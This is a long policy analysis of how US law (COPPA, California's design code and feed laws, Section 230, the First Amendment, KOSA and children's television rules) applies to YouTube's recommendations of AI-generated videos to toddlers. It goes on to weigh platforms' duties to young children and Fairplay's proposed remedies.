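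### COPPA and the Made for Kids label

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, covers websites and apps directed to children under 13. Before such a service collects personal information from a child, it must tell the parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent. Personal information includes identifiers that let a service recognise a device over time, so it can break the law without learning the child's name.

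In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had collected children's information without parental consent. The FTC received $136 million, by far its largest COPPA penalty at the time, and New York received the other $34 million. The settlement also required YouTube to build a system for channel owners to identify videos directed at children, according to the law firm Willkie (2019). That system became the Made for Kids label.

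YouTube treats anyone watching a labelled video as a child. The father who left "Wheels on the Bus" playing on his phone would get a child's privacy protections on that video, even though he signed in as an adult. YouTube doesn't have to work out who is holding the phone, which avoids a weakness of the British code.

Two FTC commissioners dissented from the settlement. One, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted a "technological backstop" to ensure that behavioural advertising to children stopped, according to *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC expected the companies' business model to change little. YouTube switched off personalised advertising on labelled videos but went on recommending them much as before.

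The loss of advertising income may have hurt careful producers more than slop makers. Suppose it cut earnings from $10 to $2 per thousand views, the midpoints of the weak estimates given earlier for adults' and children's videos. A video that cost $1 to make would then need 400 more views to break even (500 instead of 100), while a $5,000 animation would need 2 million more (2.5 million instead of 500,000), which would be much harder to get.

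### Does COPPA allow personalised recommendations?

COPPA lets a service collect a device identifier without asking a parent if it uses the identifier only to support its "internal operations". The FTC's rule lists seven activities that count, such as keeping the service secure, showing advertisements that match the page, and personalising content. But the service can't use the information for behavioural advertising or "to amass a profile on a specific individual", as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*.

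A recommender that learns from a child's watch history seems to fall under both the permission to personalise content and the ban on profiling. YouTube can argue that choosing the next video personalises content. A critic can reply that a record of a child's last 100 videos, used to predict what they will click, is a profile. When the FTC explained the personalisation item in 2013, its examples were saved game scores and a choice of character, which are much simpler than a modern recommender. The exception probably covers offering another episode of the same programme, but it is less clear that it covers a detailed model of one child's interests. YouTube doesn't need the exception if a parent has consented, for instance when setting up a supervised account.

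In December 2023 the FTC proposed a limit that would have addressed part of this problem by stopping companies from relying on the exception when they used children's data to "encourage or prompt use" of a service. The FTC left this limit out of the final rule in 2025, according to the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and Loeb & Loeb (2025). It also dropped a requirement for separate parental consent to use children's data to maximise engagement, according to another firm, FKKS.

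Even if the FTC had kept these limits, they might not have changed which video plays next. The usual example was a push notification that draws a child back to an app. YouTube could have argued that its recommender helps a child who is already watching find a video, though that argument would have been harder to defend if the recommender was trained to lengthen viewing sessions.

The changes that survived mostly concern privacy. The FTC's notice in the Federal Register (2025) adds biometric identifiers, such as those used to recognise a face, to the definition of personal information. Companies also need separate consent for targeted advertising and had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to Mondaq.

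GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, points out that the FTC could still act against engagement techniques under its general power to stop unfair business practices. The FTC would have to show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. A two-year-old can't avoid autoplay, but substantial injury would be much harder to prove, given the state of the research.

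### Disney's mislabelled videos

The Made for Kids label protects a child only if the uploader applies it. In September 2025 the US government accused Disney of setting the audience for whole YouTube channels without checking each video, so some children's videos were labelled "not made for kids". According to the FTC, this let YouTube collect young viewers' data and use it for targeted advertising. Autoplay could also take those children to other videos not made for kids, and the comments were open. A federal judge later finalised an order that requires Disney to pay $10 million and set up a programme to review its videos individually, the FTC reported.

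A maker of AI slop might deliberately label children's videos as "not made for kids", since that label brings in more advertising income. The FTC would have more trouble collecting a penalty from an anonymous channel owner abroad than from Disney. COPPA also doesn't require videos to be accurate, so a channel that correctly labels a song in which green means right has done what the law requires.

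FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that the Disney order "makes room for" age assurance, technology that checks or estimates a user's age. Age assurance could protect a ten-year-old with their own account from a mislabelled video. But if YouTube relied on age assurance instead of the label, a toddler using a parent's account could lose the only protection that doesn't depend on who signed in.

### California's design code in court

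California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, taking the British code as its model, as Courthouse News' *Internet trade group wins new injunction against California's kids privacy law* (2025) notes. The Act covers businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use. Penalties run to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued before the Act took effect. The courts have since changed direction several times:

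- In 2023 a federal district court blocked the whole Act.
- In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, kept the block on compulsory risk reports but told the lower court to reconsider most of the rest.
- In March 2025 the district court blocked the whole Act again.
- On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted much of that block, but kept it for the rules on children's data and manipulative design.

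These are all preliminary rulings on whether NetChoice is likely to win. The latest is the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), which also sets out the reasoning of the 2024 decision.

The free-speech objection succeeded against the risk reports. Each company would have had to assess how its service might harm children, considering its algorithms, autoplay and any harmful content, and then reduce the risks. The court reasoned that this would force a company to give its opinion on what content is bad for children. The First Amendment protects people and companies from both censorship and being forced to express opinions. YouTube must assess very similar risks under the EU's Digital Services Act, but California probably can't require it to do so in this form.

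The rules on data failed because the court found them too vague. The Act would have banned uses of a child's data that are "materially detrimental" to the child's wellbeing, and some exceptions depended on the "best interests of children". California gave clear examples, such as using data to recommend tobacco or put a child in touch with an abuser. The court asked about harder cases, such as sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. Critics of toddlers' videos complain about something close to distraction, so the Act was unclear about the harm that most concerns them.

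California also argued that "best interests" is a familiar standard from custody cases. But a custody judge hears evidence about one child, while a platform would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. The ICO can deal with this by publishing guidance and examples, but the Ninth Circuit wanted the Act itself to make the limits clear.

California did better on the parts of the Act that NetChoice had attacked with a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a rule for everyone. The challenger must show that the rule's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. The Act might cover ride-hailing and payment apps as well as video, and NetChoice had not shown how it would affect them. YouTube could still bring a narrower case about its own service.

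| What the Act requires | What it could mean for a toddler's feed | After March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | YouTube assesses the effects of autoplay and its recommender | Blocked on free-speech grounds |
| No profiling by default, with exceptions | YouTube has to justify using the child's watch history | Blocked as vague |
| No harmful use of a child's data | YouTube can't use data to choose videos that harm the child | Blocked as vague |
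| No manipulative designs that harm a child | Some countdowns and thumbnails might break the rule | Blocked as vague |
| Age estimation | YouTube estimates ages or gives everyone children's privacy protections | No longer blocked |
| High privacy settings by default | Personalisation might have to start switched off | Probably in force, but NetChoice disagrees |
| Enforcement of published policies | YouTube has to act on its own quality rules | Unclear |

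NetChoice emphasises that five of the six provisions at issue remain blocked, while Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* lists many requirements that companies must now follow. Both descriptions are fair, but most of the surviving requirements concern things like location tracking and readable privacy notices. The blocked provisions are the ones that would have affected the recommender directly.

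The duty to enforce published policies, in the last row, could matter a good deal because YouTube's quality principles already describe "deceptively educational" videos. Loeb & Loeb list this duty as now in force. The Ninth Circuit noted that the duty was not at issue in the appeal, but it lifted the rest of the lower court's order without mentioning an exception for it. Even if the duty applies, YouTube can answer, as it could in Britain, that its policy commits it only to restricting the maker's income.

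The surviving provisions could take effect from 2 April 2026, according to *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The case then returned to the district court, which could block some of them again.

### Laws on feeds and autoplay

Other states have passed design codes too. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, warns that these codes may face similar challenges because they contain some of the terms the court found vague. Vermont tried to be more specific in its code, which is due to take effect in January 2027 and lists compulsive use and emotional distress among the harms that companies must avoid causing. Nebraska's code relies more on tools, such as those for limiting time and opting out of personalised recommendations. Both approaches suit teenagers better than toddlers, because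 it is hard to say when a two-year-old's viewing is compulsive, and a two-year-old can't opt out of recommendations.

California has also passed two laws aimed at specific features, which avoid much of the vagueness. The earlier one, SB 976, bars companies from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. It now applies to users a company knows are minors, and from January 2027 companies must take steps to establish users' ages. A federal judge refused to block the law in August, calling a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what people will find interesting aren't protected speech (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*).

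The second law, AB 1709, bars personalised feeds, endless scrolling and autoplay for children under 16 from 1 January 2027. They can still have accounts without those features, according to Common Sense Media, which supported the law. Google, Meta and TikTok each sued in November. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* that TikTok compared its feed to the choices made by bookstores and television networks. In early December the law was still due to take effect on time unless a court intervened, according to KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates*.

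The ban on autoplay is probably the most useful part of either law for toddlers. It applies however the platform picks the next video, unlike the British code's warning about autoplay. But AB 1709 requires companies to take reasonable measures to find out users' ages. As in Britain, these measures could miss a toddler using a parent's account, unless watching several nursery rhymes in a row counts as evidence that the viewer is a child.

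Courts elsewhere have reached different conclusions about related laws. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt and opposes such laws, argues that the judges relied on selected horror stories and ignored research showing that the issue is more complicated. The Supreme Court may eventually have to settle the disagreement.

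### The video, the ranking and autoplay

A parent who wants to sue YouTube, or a state that wants to regulate it, faces two obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, shields platforms from most lawsuits over material that other people post. The First Amendment limits how the government can regulate speech, whoever is speaking. How much each protects YouTube depends on what the complaint is about.

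| Target | Example of a complaint | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video | The song teaches that green means right | Protects YouTube, unless it helped to create the video | Protects most videos, including bad ones |
| The ranking | YouTube chose to play that song next | Appeals courts disagree | Protects editorial choices, but perhaps not a feed that only follows behaviour |
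| Autoplay | Videos kept coming for four hours | Weaker, since the feature is YouTube's own | Unsettled, but rules that ignore content have a better chance |

The videos themselves are the hardest thing to regulate. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, so a ban on silly cartoons would have little chance in court. US broadcasters have to show some educational programmes for children, but they use public airwaves under licence. Section 230 also protects YouTube from being sued as the publisher of a false lesson that somebody else made. It doesn't protect a company from claims about material it helped to create. Google's Veo model is built into YouTube Shorts, so a parent might argue that Google partly created a harmful clip made with Veo, though the law on this is unsettled.

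The ranking is more complicated because YouTube's two defences conflict. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform is expressing itself when it arranges posts according to its own standards, but left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave. Masnick describes a Florida judge's ruling in June 2026 that again treated content moderation as protected speech. But if a recommendation is YouTube's own speech, it may no longer count as somebody else's material under Section 230. The Third Circuit reasoned this way in 2024, when it let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended. The Second Circuit had earlier taken the opposite view in a case about Facebook.

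A platform that recommends toddlers' videos because they tell good stories is applying its own standard, so the First Amendment probably protects its recommendations well. The case for treating a feed as speech is weaker if the feed only maximises watch time. A state may therefore be able to ban watch-time feeds for children, but it would have great difficulty ordering YouTube to promote good stories.

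Autoplay is the easiest of the three to regulate. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue Snapchat over a filter that showed how fast the user was travelling, because the complaint was about the product's design and not about anyone's post. A complaint that autoplay ran for four hours without a stopping point is similar, because it would be the same if every video were an episode of *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*. A complaint about a jumbled alphabet depends on what the video shows. YouTube can reply that autoplay does nothing without videos to play, and that any claim about autoplay is therefore partly about content.

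### The $6 million verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health and awarded her $6 million, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. She said she had become addicted to their services as a child, Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Her case was about the design of those services, and the jury held the companies responsible for making them addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

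The judge refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June, and both companies continued their challenge in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026; Talk 650 KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, though an appeal ruling might. Ortutay reports that Meta has since agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state. But four school districts failed to revive their claims against Meta, YouTube and others in a California appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. A nursery that sued YouTube over its pupils' behaviour would probably struggle too.

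A toddler's family could complain about some of the same features, including autoplay and an endless feed. They might have a stronger argument that the design is unreasonable, because a two-year-old has so little ability to stop watching. Google would answer that a parent turned on the video and could have turned it off.

An injury and its cause would be harder to prove for a toddler. A young woman can describe her own distress to a jury, and doctors can testify about it, but a toddler's family might have to rely on late talking, which has many causes. A civil plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. In the invented survey described earlier, 100 of the 400 heavy viewers were late talkers. Even if video caused the whole difference between heavy and light viewers, about 67 of those 100 would have talked late anyway, so the chance that video caused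 any one child's delay would be about a third. Among children for whom video had replaced conversation, the chance would rise to a half, which still isn't more likely than not, so a family would need further evidence about their own child.

The cause would be much clearer if a child choked while copying a video of a baby eating whole grapes. But that claim would be about the video's content, so Section 230 would probably protect YouTube unless the court treated the recommendation as YouTube's own act. The most easily proven injuries therefore tend to come from the content of videos, which is the hardest part of the service to sue over.

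### What Congress has and hasn't passed

The Kids Online Safety Act would create a national rule on design, but the House and Senate disagree about its main provision (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). The Senate version includes a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. The House passed its own package without that duty in June 2026, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote the Act, had already called the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026).

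On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act and sent it to the full chamber (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It had not become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will expire and supporters will have to start again in the new Congress.

The committee advanced four proposals that day, covering addictive design and AI chatbots (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A chatbot rule wouldn't apply to a cartoon that a child only watches. The duty of care might help with autoplay, but a regulator would still have to link a toddler's viewing to one of the harms in the Act. No federal law specifically covers AI-generated videos for children.

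### Duties already in force

Suppose the father's forty clips played in Los Angeles in December 2026. YouTube would already have several legal duties, although none depends on whether AI made the clips:

- **Data.** On clips labelled Made for Kids, YouTube can't use the viewer's data for behavioural advertising without a parent's consent. It can use an identifier for internal operations, which probably includes at least simple recommendations.
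- **Labels.** Creators must be able to mark videos as directed at children. If a maker leaves the label off, the child may lose these protections until someone notices.
- **Privacy settings.** California's code requires YouTube either to estimate users' ages or to give everyone the privacy protections meant for children.
- **Feeds.** Under SB 976, YouTube needs a parent's consent to personalise a feed for a user it knows to be a minor. On the father's account, it could deny knowing.
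- **Design.** A family can argue in court that YouTube designed its service carelessly, although the companies are still appealing the verdict that supports this argument.
- **Honesty.** The FTC can act if YouTube misleads parents about its service.

The duty of honesty could be useful because it applies to YouTube's own promises. YouTube says it allows only a few high-quality AI channels in YouTube Kids. If that were untrue, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive without having to define a good cartoon or prove that a bad one delays a child's speech. The FTC would need to know which channels YouTube had approved, and it could demand the list.

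## What do platforms owe very young children?

Platforms owe very young children reasonable care in choosing videos for them, and more care on a service they offer as a children's product. The duty is the same whether a person or an AI model made the video. It is a moral duty, so it doesn't depend on what a court would enforce. The best-known demands on YouTube, which Fairplay set out in April 2026, mostly concern whether videos are AI-generated rather than whether they are bad.

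### Four reasons for a duty

Two-year-olds can't agree to terms of service, and a baby strapped into a pushchair can't walk away from the screen, so somebody has to look after their interests. It needn't be YouTube, since parents could be responsible for them there, as they are in a supermarket. But a parent's consent has limits. The father who put on "Wheels on the Bus" agreed to that song and perhaps to others like it, but he couldn't have known that an AI-generated video of a horse with arms would follow.

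YouTube chooses what young children see, in the sense that its recommender ranks some clips above millions of others. In this respect it is more like a broadcaster than a telephone company, which carries whatever its customers say. No employee picks each clip, but engineers decide what the recommender should favour, so the company is responsible for results it could predict, such as a run of flashy clips after a nursery rhyme, even if it couldn't predict each one. A charity running the same feed without advertisements would owe children the same care, so profit adds less to the argument than campaigners suggest. But advertising revenue lets YouTube pay reviewers, and it also gives the company a reason to be lenient with whatever keeps children watching.

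A company also takes on a duty when it invites people to rely on it, as YouTube does when it offers parents a separate app for children. YouTube can answer that families on the main site should have used the app, but that is less convincing because the company promoted its young audience to advertisers. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the complaint behind the 2019 privacy settlement quoted a presentation in which the company told toy brands that YouTube was the new "Saturday Morning Cartoons". Meanwhile, the company told the people who supplied its videos that it had no users under 13.

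Finally, only YouTube can see and change what its recommender offers toddlers in millions of homes. Being able to help doesn't always create a duty; someone with a spare room doesn't owe it to a stranger. But YouTube's access and control weaken the argument that parents should check for themselves, because a parent sees only one feed and has no say in the ranking. They also give YouTube a reason to publish what it knows, such as how much of toddlers' viewing is AI-generated.

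Fairplay cites YouTube's deletion of 150,000 videos in 2017 as proof that the platform can act on a large scale. The deletions show that YouTube can remove videos quickly, but not that it can tell a bad alphabet lesson from a good one.

### The child's best interests

Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, children's best interests must be a primary consideration in decisions that affect them. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* applies this principle to digital services. It is guidance for governments and doesn't bind companies, and the United States has never ratified the Convention. But the comment says that businesses should respect children's rights, and it asks governments to require businesses to assess their effects on children and publish the results.

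Several of the committee's passages apply well to videos for toddlers. The committee writes that devices should not replace time with other people, and that precautions may be necessary in the earliest years, depending on a technology's design and purpose. It also wants governments to stop businesses from targeting children with highly persuasive designs that put commercial interests first. Its statement that recommenders should not put paid content ahead of "children's choices" applies less well, because slop makers don't usually pay for promotion and toddlers are barely making a choice when they tap on a video.

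A child's best interests include more than protection. The committee asks governments to support good material in minority languages, and says that content controls should stop only harmful material. That is a reason not to block a careful lesson just because it was made with AI. The committee also wants governments to be open about the criteria they use to assess best interests. If YouTube followed the same principle, it would name the AI channels it admits to YouTube Kids and publish its criteria for admitting them.

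### What happened with television

Americans have already had a similar argument about television. *Lessons from children's television* (Calvert and Kotler, 2003) reports that broadcasters spent years promising to improve children's programmes voluntarily, with little result. After 25 years of pressure from campaigners, Congress passed the Children's Television Act in 1990. It limited advertising during children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. It also required the Federal Communications Commission to consider how well a station had served children's educational needs before renewing its licence.

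At first the FCC let stations decide which programmes counted as educational. Education Week (1991) reported that Peggy Charren, president of Action for Children's Television, said it would have been hard to come up with anything weaker. A Detroit station listed the violent cartoon *GI Joe*, arguing that its heroes fought an evil capable of "mass destruction of society". Some stations broadcast their educational programmes at five in the morning.

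In 1997 the FCC introduced the three-hour rule. Stations got quicker licence renewal if they showed at least three hours of educational programmes a week, between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., with a label on screen. More programmes then aired when children were awake. But in Philadelphia, where researchers tracked the effects, the number of educational programmes did not rise, and the share they rated highly educational fell from 43% in 1996–97 to about a third two years later.

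Preschoolers gained little from the three-hour rule for educational television. Jordan (2000), in *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?*, found that only 7% of the educational programmes on Philadelphia's ten commercial stations were for them. Jordan rated 23% of the episodes "minimally educational" and reported that parents had little idea what the labels meant. A national study of the 2007–08 season, described in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Quality, quantity lacking in children's educational TV, study says*, also rated 23% of programmes minimally educational and found that 59% of stations showed only the three-hour minimum.

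The rule probably did some good for older children. Calvert and Kotler found that children aged about 7 to 12 reported learning lessons more often from their favourite educational programmes than from their favourite entertainment. By 2019, however, few children were watching. Adults made up 95% of the audience for educational children's programmes on NBC and CBS stations, according to the FCC's *Children's Television Programming Rules; Modernization of Media Regulation Initiative* (2019). The broadcasters' trade association supplied that figure while asking for looser rules, and the FCC loosened them. According to the FCC's *Children's Educational Television*, stations must now show 156 hours a year, still an average of three a week, but have more freedom over when they show them. One of the FCC's reasons for the change was that children could find educational programmes elsewhere, including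 on YouTube and YouTube Kids, which had no duty to provide any.

A three-hour weekly quota would be harder to apply to YouTube, which, unlike a television station, needs no licence and isn't limited by a schedule. YouTube already has far more than three hours of good children's programmes, so the quota would have to cover what the recommender plays. Three hours is about 1.8% of a station's 168-hour week. For a toddler who watches an hour a day, the same share would guarantee about seven and a half minutes of educational video a week.

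The advertising limits would transfer more easily, because counting minutes of advertising doesn't require judging a video's quality. But they wouldn't improve the videos. Public funding may be a better precedent. By public television's own figures, the time children in low-income families spent watching PBS rose by 47% after it launched a 24-hour children's channel. YouTube could pay for good programmes in the same way, though it would still have to recommend them.

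### Fairplay's six demands

Fairplay sent its open letter to the heads of Google and YouTube on 1 April 2026. According to Fairplay's press release, 135 organisations and 102 experts signed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the writer Jonathan Haidt and Jenny Radesky. It asked the company to:

1. label all AI-generated content on YouTube;
2. ban AI-generated content from YouTube Kids;
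3. ban AI-generated Made for Kids videos from the main site;
4. stop recommending AI-generated content to anyone under 18;
5. give parents a switch to turn off AI-generated content, even when a child searches for it;
6. stop investing in AI-generated videos for children.

The fifth demand is ambiguous because the letter also says the switch "should be off by default". That could mean that AI content is off until a parent allows it, or that a filter is off and children see everything until a parent turns it on. Gioino described the switch in the second way, as a toggle that disables AI content and starts switched off. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said at the Brookings Institution webinar in July that the switch should be "on by default", which makes sense if she meant a filter. Fairplay almost certainly wants children protected from the start, but the letter should have been clear about that.

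Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) reported that YouTube's spokesperson, Boot Bullwinkle, responded by citing existing measures, including limits on AI channels in YouTube Kids, channel blocking and disclosure rules. His published statements did not address the demands about recommendations or investment. Franz told Gioino that YouTube was taking a "Band-Aid approach" by acting on whichever channels got press coverage.

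YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, also argued in September that the company already has safeguards, and gave this as the reason for not joining Meta's child safety settlement with US states, according to Daily Sabah's *YouTube CEO rejects joining Meta child safety settlement* (2026). In a Forbes article republished in Chinese as Huxiu's *YouTube的AI生死局* (2026), a former YouTube executive predicted that viewers' watch time would decide which videos succeed and that poor ones would eventually lose their audience. That may be true of adults, but toddlers' watch time rewards the exploding-egg videos.

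### Would the demands work?

Labels are the easiest demand to defend because careful video makers lose nothing by using them. Older children want them too. Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, reports that labelling was young people's most consistent request at seven government events. YouTube would have to decide how much AI a video can contain before it needs a label. Parents would also learn less from a label showing that a video was made with AI than from the kind the UN committee suggests, which would show whether a video is trustworthy or suitable for a child's age.

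YouTube doesn't seem to object in principle to rules that single out AI-generated content. In October it announced labels for AI-generated music, according to The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music*. It also reportedly plans to stop paying for such music (Kotzer, 2026, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*). It isn't clear whether either change will cover the nursery rhymes in AI cartoons.

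Of the three restrictions on videos, a ban on AI-generated video in YouTube Kids is the best justified, because parents choose that app for its selection. Parents could also check a complete ban more easily than the current exception for unnamed channels. However, a ban would also remove careful lessons such as Engelbrecht's.

Banning AI-generated Made for Kids videos from the main site could backfire, because slop makers could avoid the ban by leaving off the Made for Kids label. Toddlers might then see the same videos without the label's protections, while YouTube would remove an AI-generated lesson that a teacher had labelled correctly.

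The proposed ban on recommendations would restrict creators less, because anyone could still search for their videos. A right to publish a cartoon doesn't include a right to have YouTube play it to a two-year-old. But as written, the ban would cover a 17-year-old who enjoys AI comedy and miss a toddler using a parent's account. It would work better if it applied to whatever follows a children's video, whoever is signed in. Creators would also need a way to appeal, given the complaints from people who make faceless videos by hand.

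The parental switch has recent precedents. Pinterest now lets parents limit AI content in teenagers' feeds (Grace L., *Pinterest Parental Controls Now Limit AI Content for Teens*, 2026). Google has said it will turn off its AI tools for schoolchildren by default (CNA, *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default*, 2026). Google's decision covers tools rather than videos, but it shows that the company will sometimes make the protective setting the default.

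Ending Google's investment in Animaj would remove a conflict of interest, but wouldn't take a single clip out of the feed.

Banning videos because they are AI-generated would also restrict the use of AI to translate good programmes, as Lowenstein suggests. A human-made episode with an AI-generated voice in Quechua might count as AI-generated, and a child who speaks Quechua may have few alternatives. This use of AI is still mostly unrealised, though, and slop makers can translate their videos just as cheaply. YouTube would need reviewers who speak each language to tell good programmes from slop.

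### Acting before the evidence is in

Fairplay argues that Google must act because there is no evidence that AI slop is safe for children. Proof of lasting harm could take years to gather, and today's toddlers would be at school by then. But researchers haven't shown that most human-made children's videos are safe either, so applied strictly, this argument would require YouTube to remove nearly everything toddlers watch.

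A more useful test is whether the chance of harm, multiplied by its size, outweighs the burden of the precaution. Ending autoplay after a nursery rhyme requires only one tap from a parent who wants another video, so even a small chance of modest harm could justify it. Removing the only counting song in a child's language requires stronger evidence of harm.

The letter also overstates what researchers know. It acknowledges that much about the effects of AI content is unknown, but then suggests that the videos are "already having profound impacts" on children. It also applies the 5% figure to videos labelled educational, when the figure covers everything the children watched. The case for cheap precautions doesn't depend on these claims.

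### What is left to parents

Parents decide whether a toddler watches at all, and no platform can take over that responsibility. Lowenstein told the Brookings webinar that his mother let him watch *The Dukes of Hazzard*, a television series he loved as a boy, as long as he stomped his foot or snapped his fingers at every sexist moment. The lesson was clever, but it works only if the child is old enough to understand the rule and an adult is there at first to explain it.

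The father making dinner can't do anything similar. To check 40 half-minute clips, he would have to watch for 20 minutes, which is all the time he hoped to gain. Radesky said that exhausted parents turn to YouTube because it is already on their phones and televisions. She would rather ask how YouTube could improve than how parents should. A fair division would let parents decide when and how long a child watches, and make the platform responsible for what plays when nobody is choosing the videos.

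Many of YouTube's existing limits still depend on the parent. For example, YouTube did not offer families in the United Arab Emirates supervised accounts with limits on Shorts until July 2026, and a parent has to set one up (Dayanand, *YouTube rolls out supervised child accounts for UAE families*).

### One evening under four remedies

The father's 40 clips can show how the main remedies differ. Suppose AI models made 16 of them, of which 14 are slop and two are careful lessons. People made the other 24, half of them good and half junk, so 26 of the 40 clips are bad. Suppose also that the recommender replaces anything YouTube removes with more of what remains, in the same proportions.

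| Remedy | Clips that play | Bad clips | Careful AI lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 26 | 2 |
| Ban on all AI-generated videos | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Admission by quality | 40 | about 7 | about 5 |
| A stop after ten minutes | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| No advertising | 40 | 26 at first | 2 |

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI reduces the number of bad clips by only six, because human-made junk replaces half of the clips it removes. The figure for admission by quality assumes that reviewers accept nine in ten good clips and one in ten bad ones. Admission by quality would still beat the ban with much less accurate reviewers, as long as they accepted fewer than about half of the bad clips.

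The result depends on how much human-made junk there is. If only three of the 24 human-made clips were bad, the ban would leave five bad clips and admission by quality would leave three. The ban might then be the better choice if it were cheaper to enforce. But Woods and colleagues found that only about one in six videos that toddlers watched taught in a way that suited them, and most of those videos predate the AI wave. The rest may include harmless fun, but the finding suggests that there are many poor human-made videos.

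Removing advertising would immediately spare children the advertisements, but the same clips would still play. Over time it would discourage some slop makers, and probably some good producers too. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of YouTube's January 2020 limits on personalisation on children's videos. Creators of children's videos produced 13% less content, the share of original content fell by 11%, and viewers' ratings fell by 10%. The paper's published version compares children's channels with others among 5,066 top American channels.

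The decline is a warning, but it doesn't reliably predict what would happen now. YouTube switched off notifications and some other features at the same time, so the loss of advertising income may not explain the whole decline. The pandemic began soon afterwards and may have affected children's channels differently from others. The study covers leading channels from before the AI wave, so its findings may not apply to people who upload thousands of one-dollar clips. YouTube could avoid punishing good producers by removing advertising only from bad videos, but it would need the same reviewers as it would to admit videos by quality, and the bad videos would still be available.

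The ten-minute stop doesn't require anyone to judge a video. It halves the number of bad clips, but leaves their share unchanged and interrupts dinner. If YouTube also admitted videos by quality, three or four of the 20 clips played would be bad. The father could ask for the full 20 minutes if he needed them.

YouTube could require every video on YouTube Kids to pass a quality review. On the main site, it could require this only for videos that the recommender plays after a Made for Kids video, which the child hasn't asked for. Creators could still publish unreviewed videos there, and adults could still find them.
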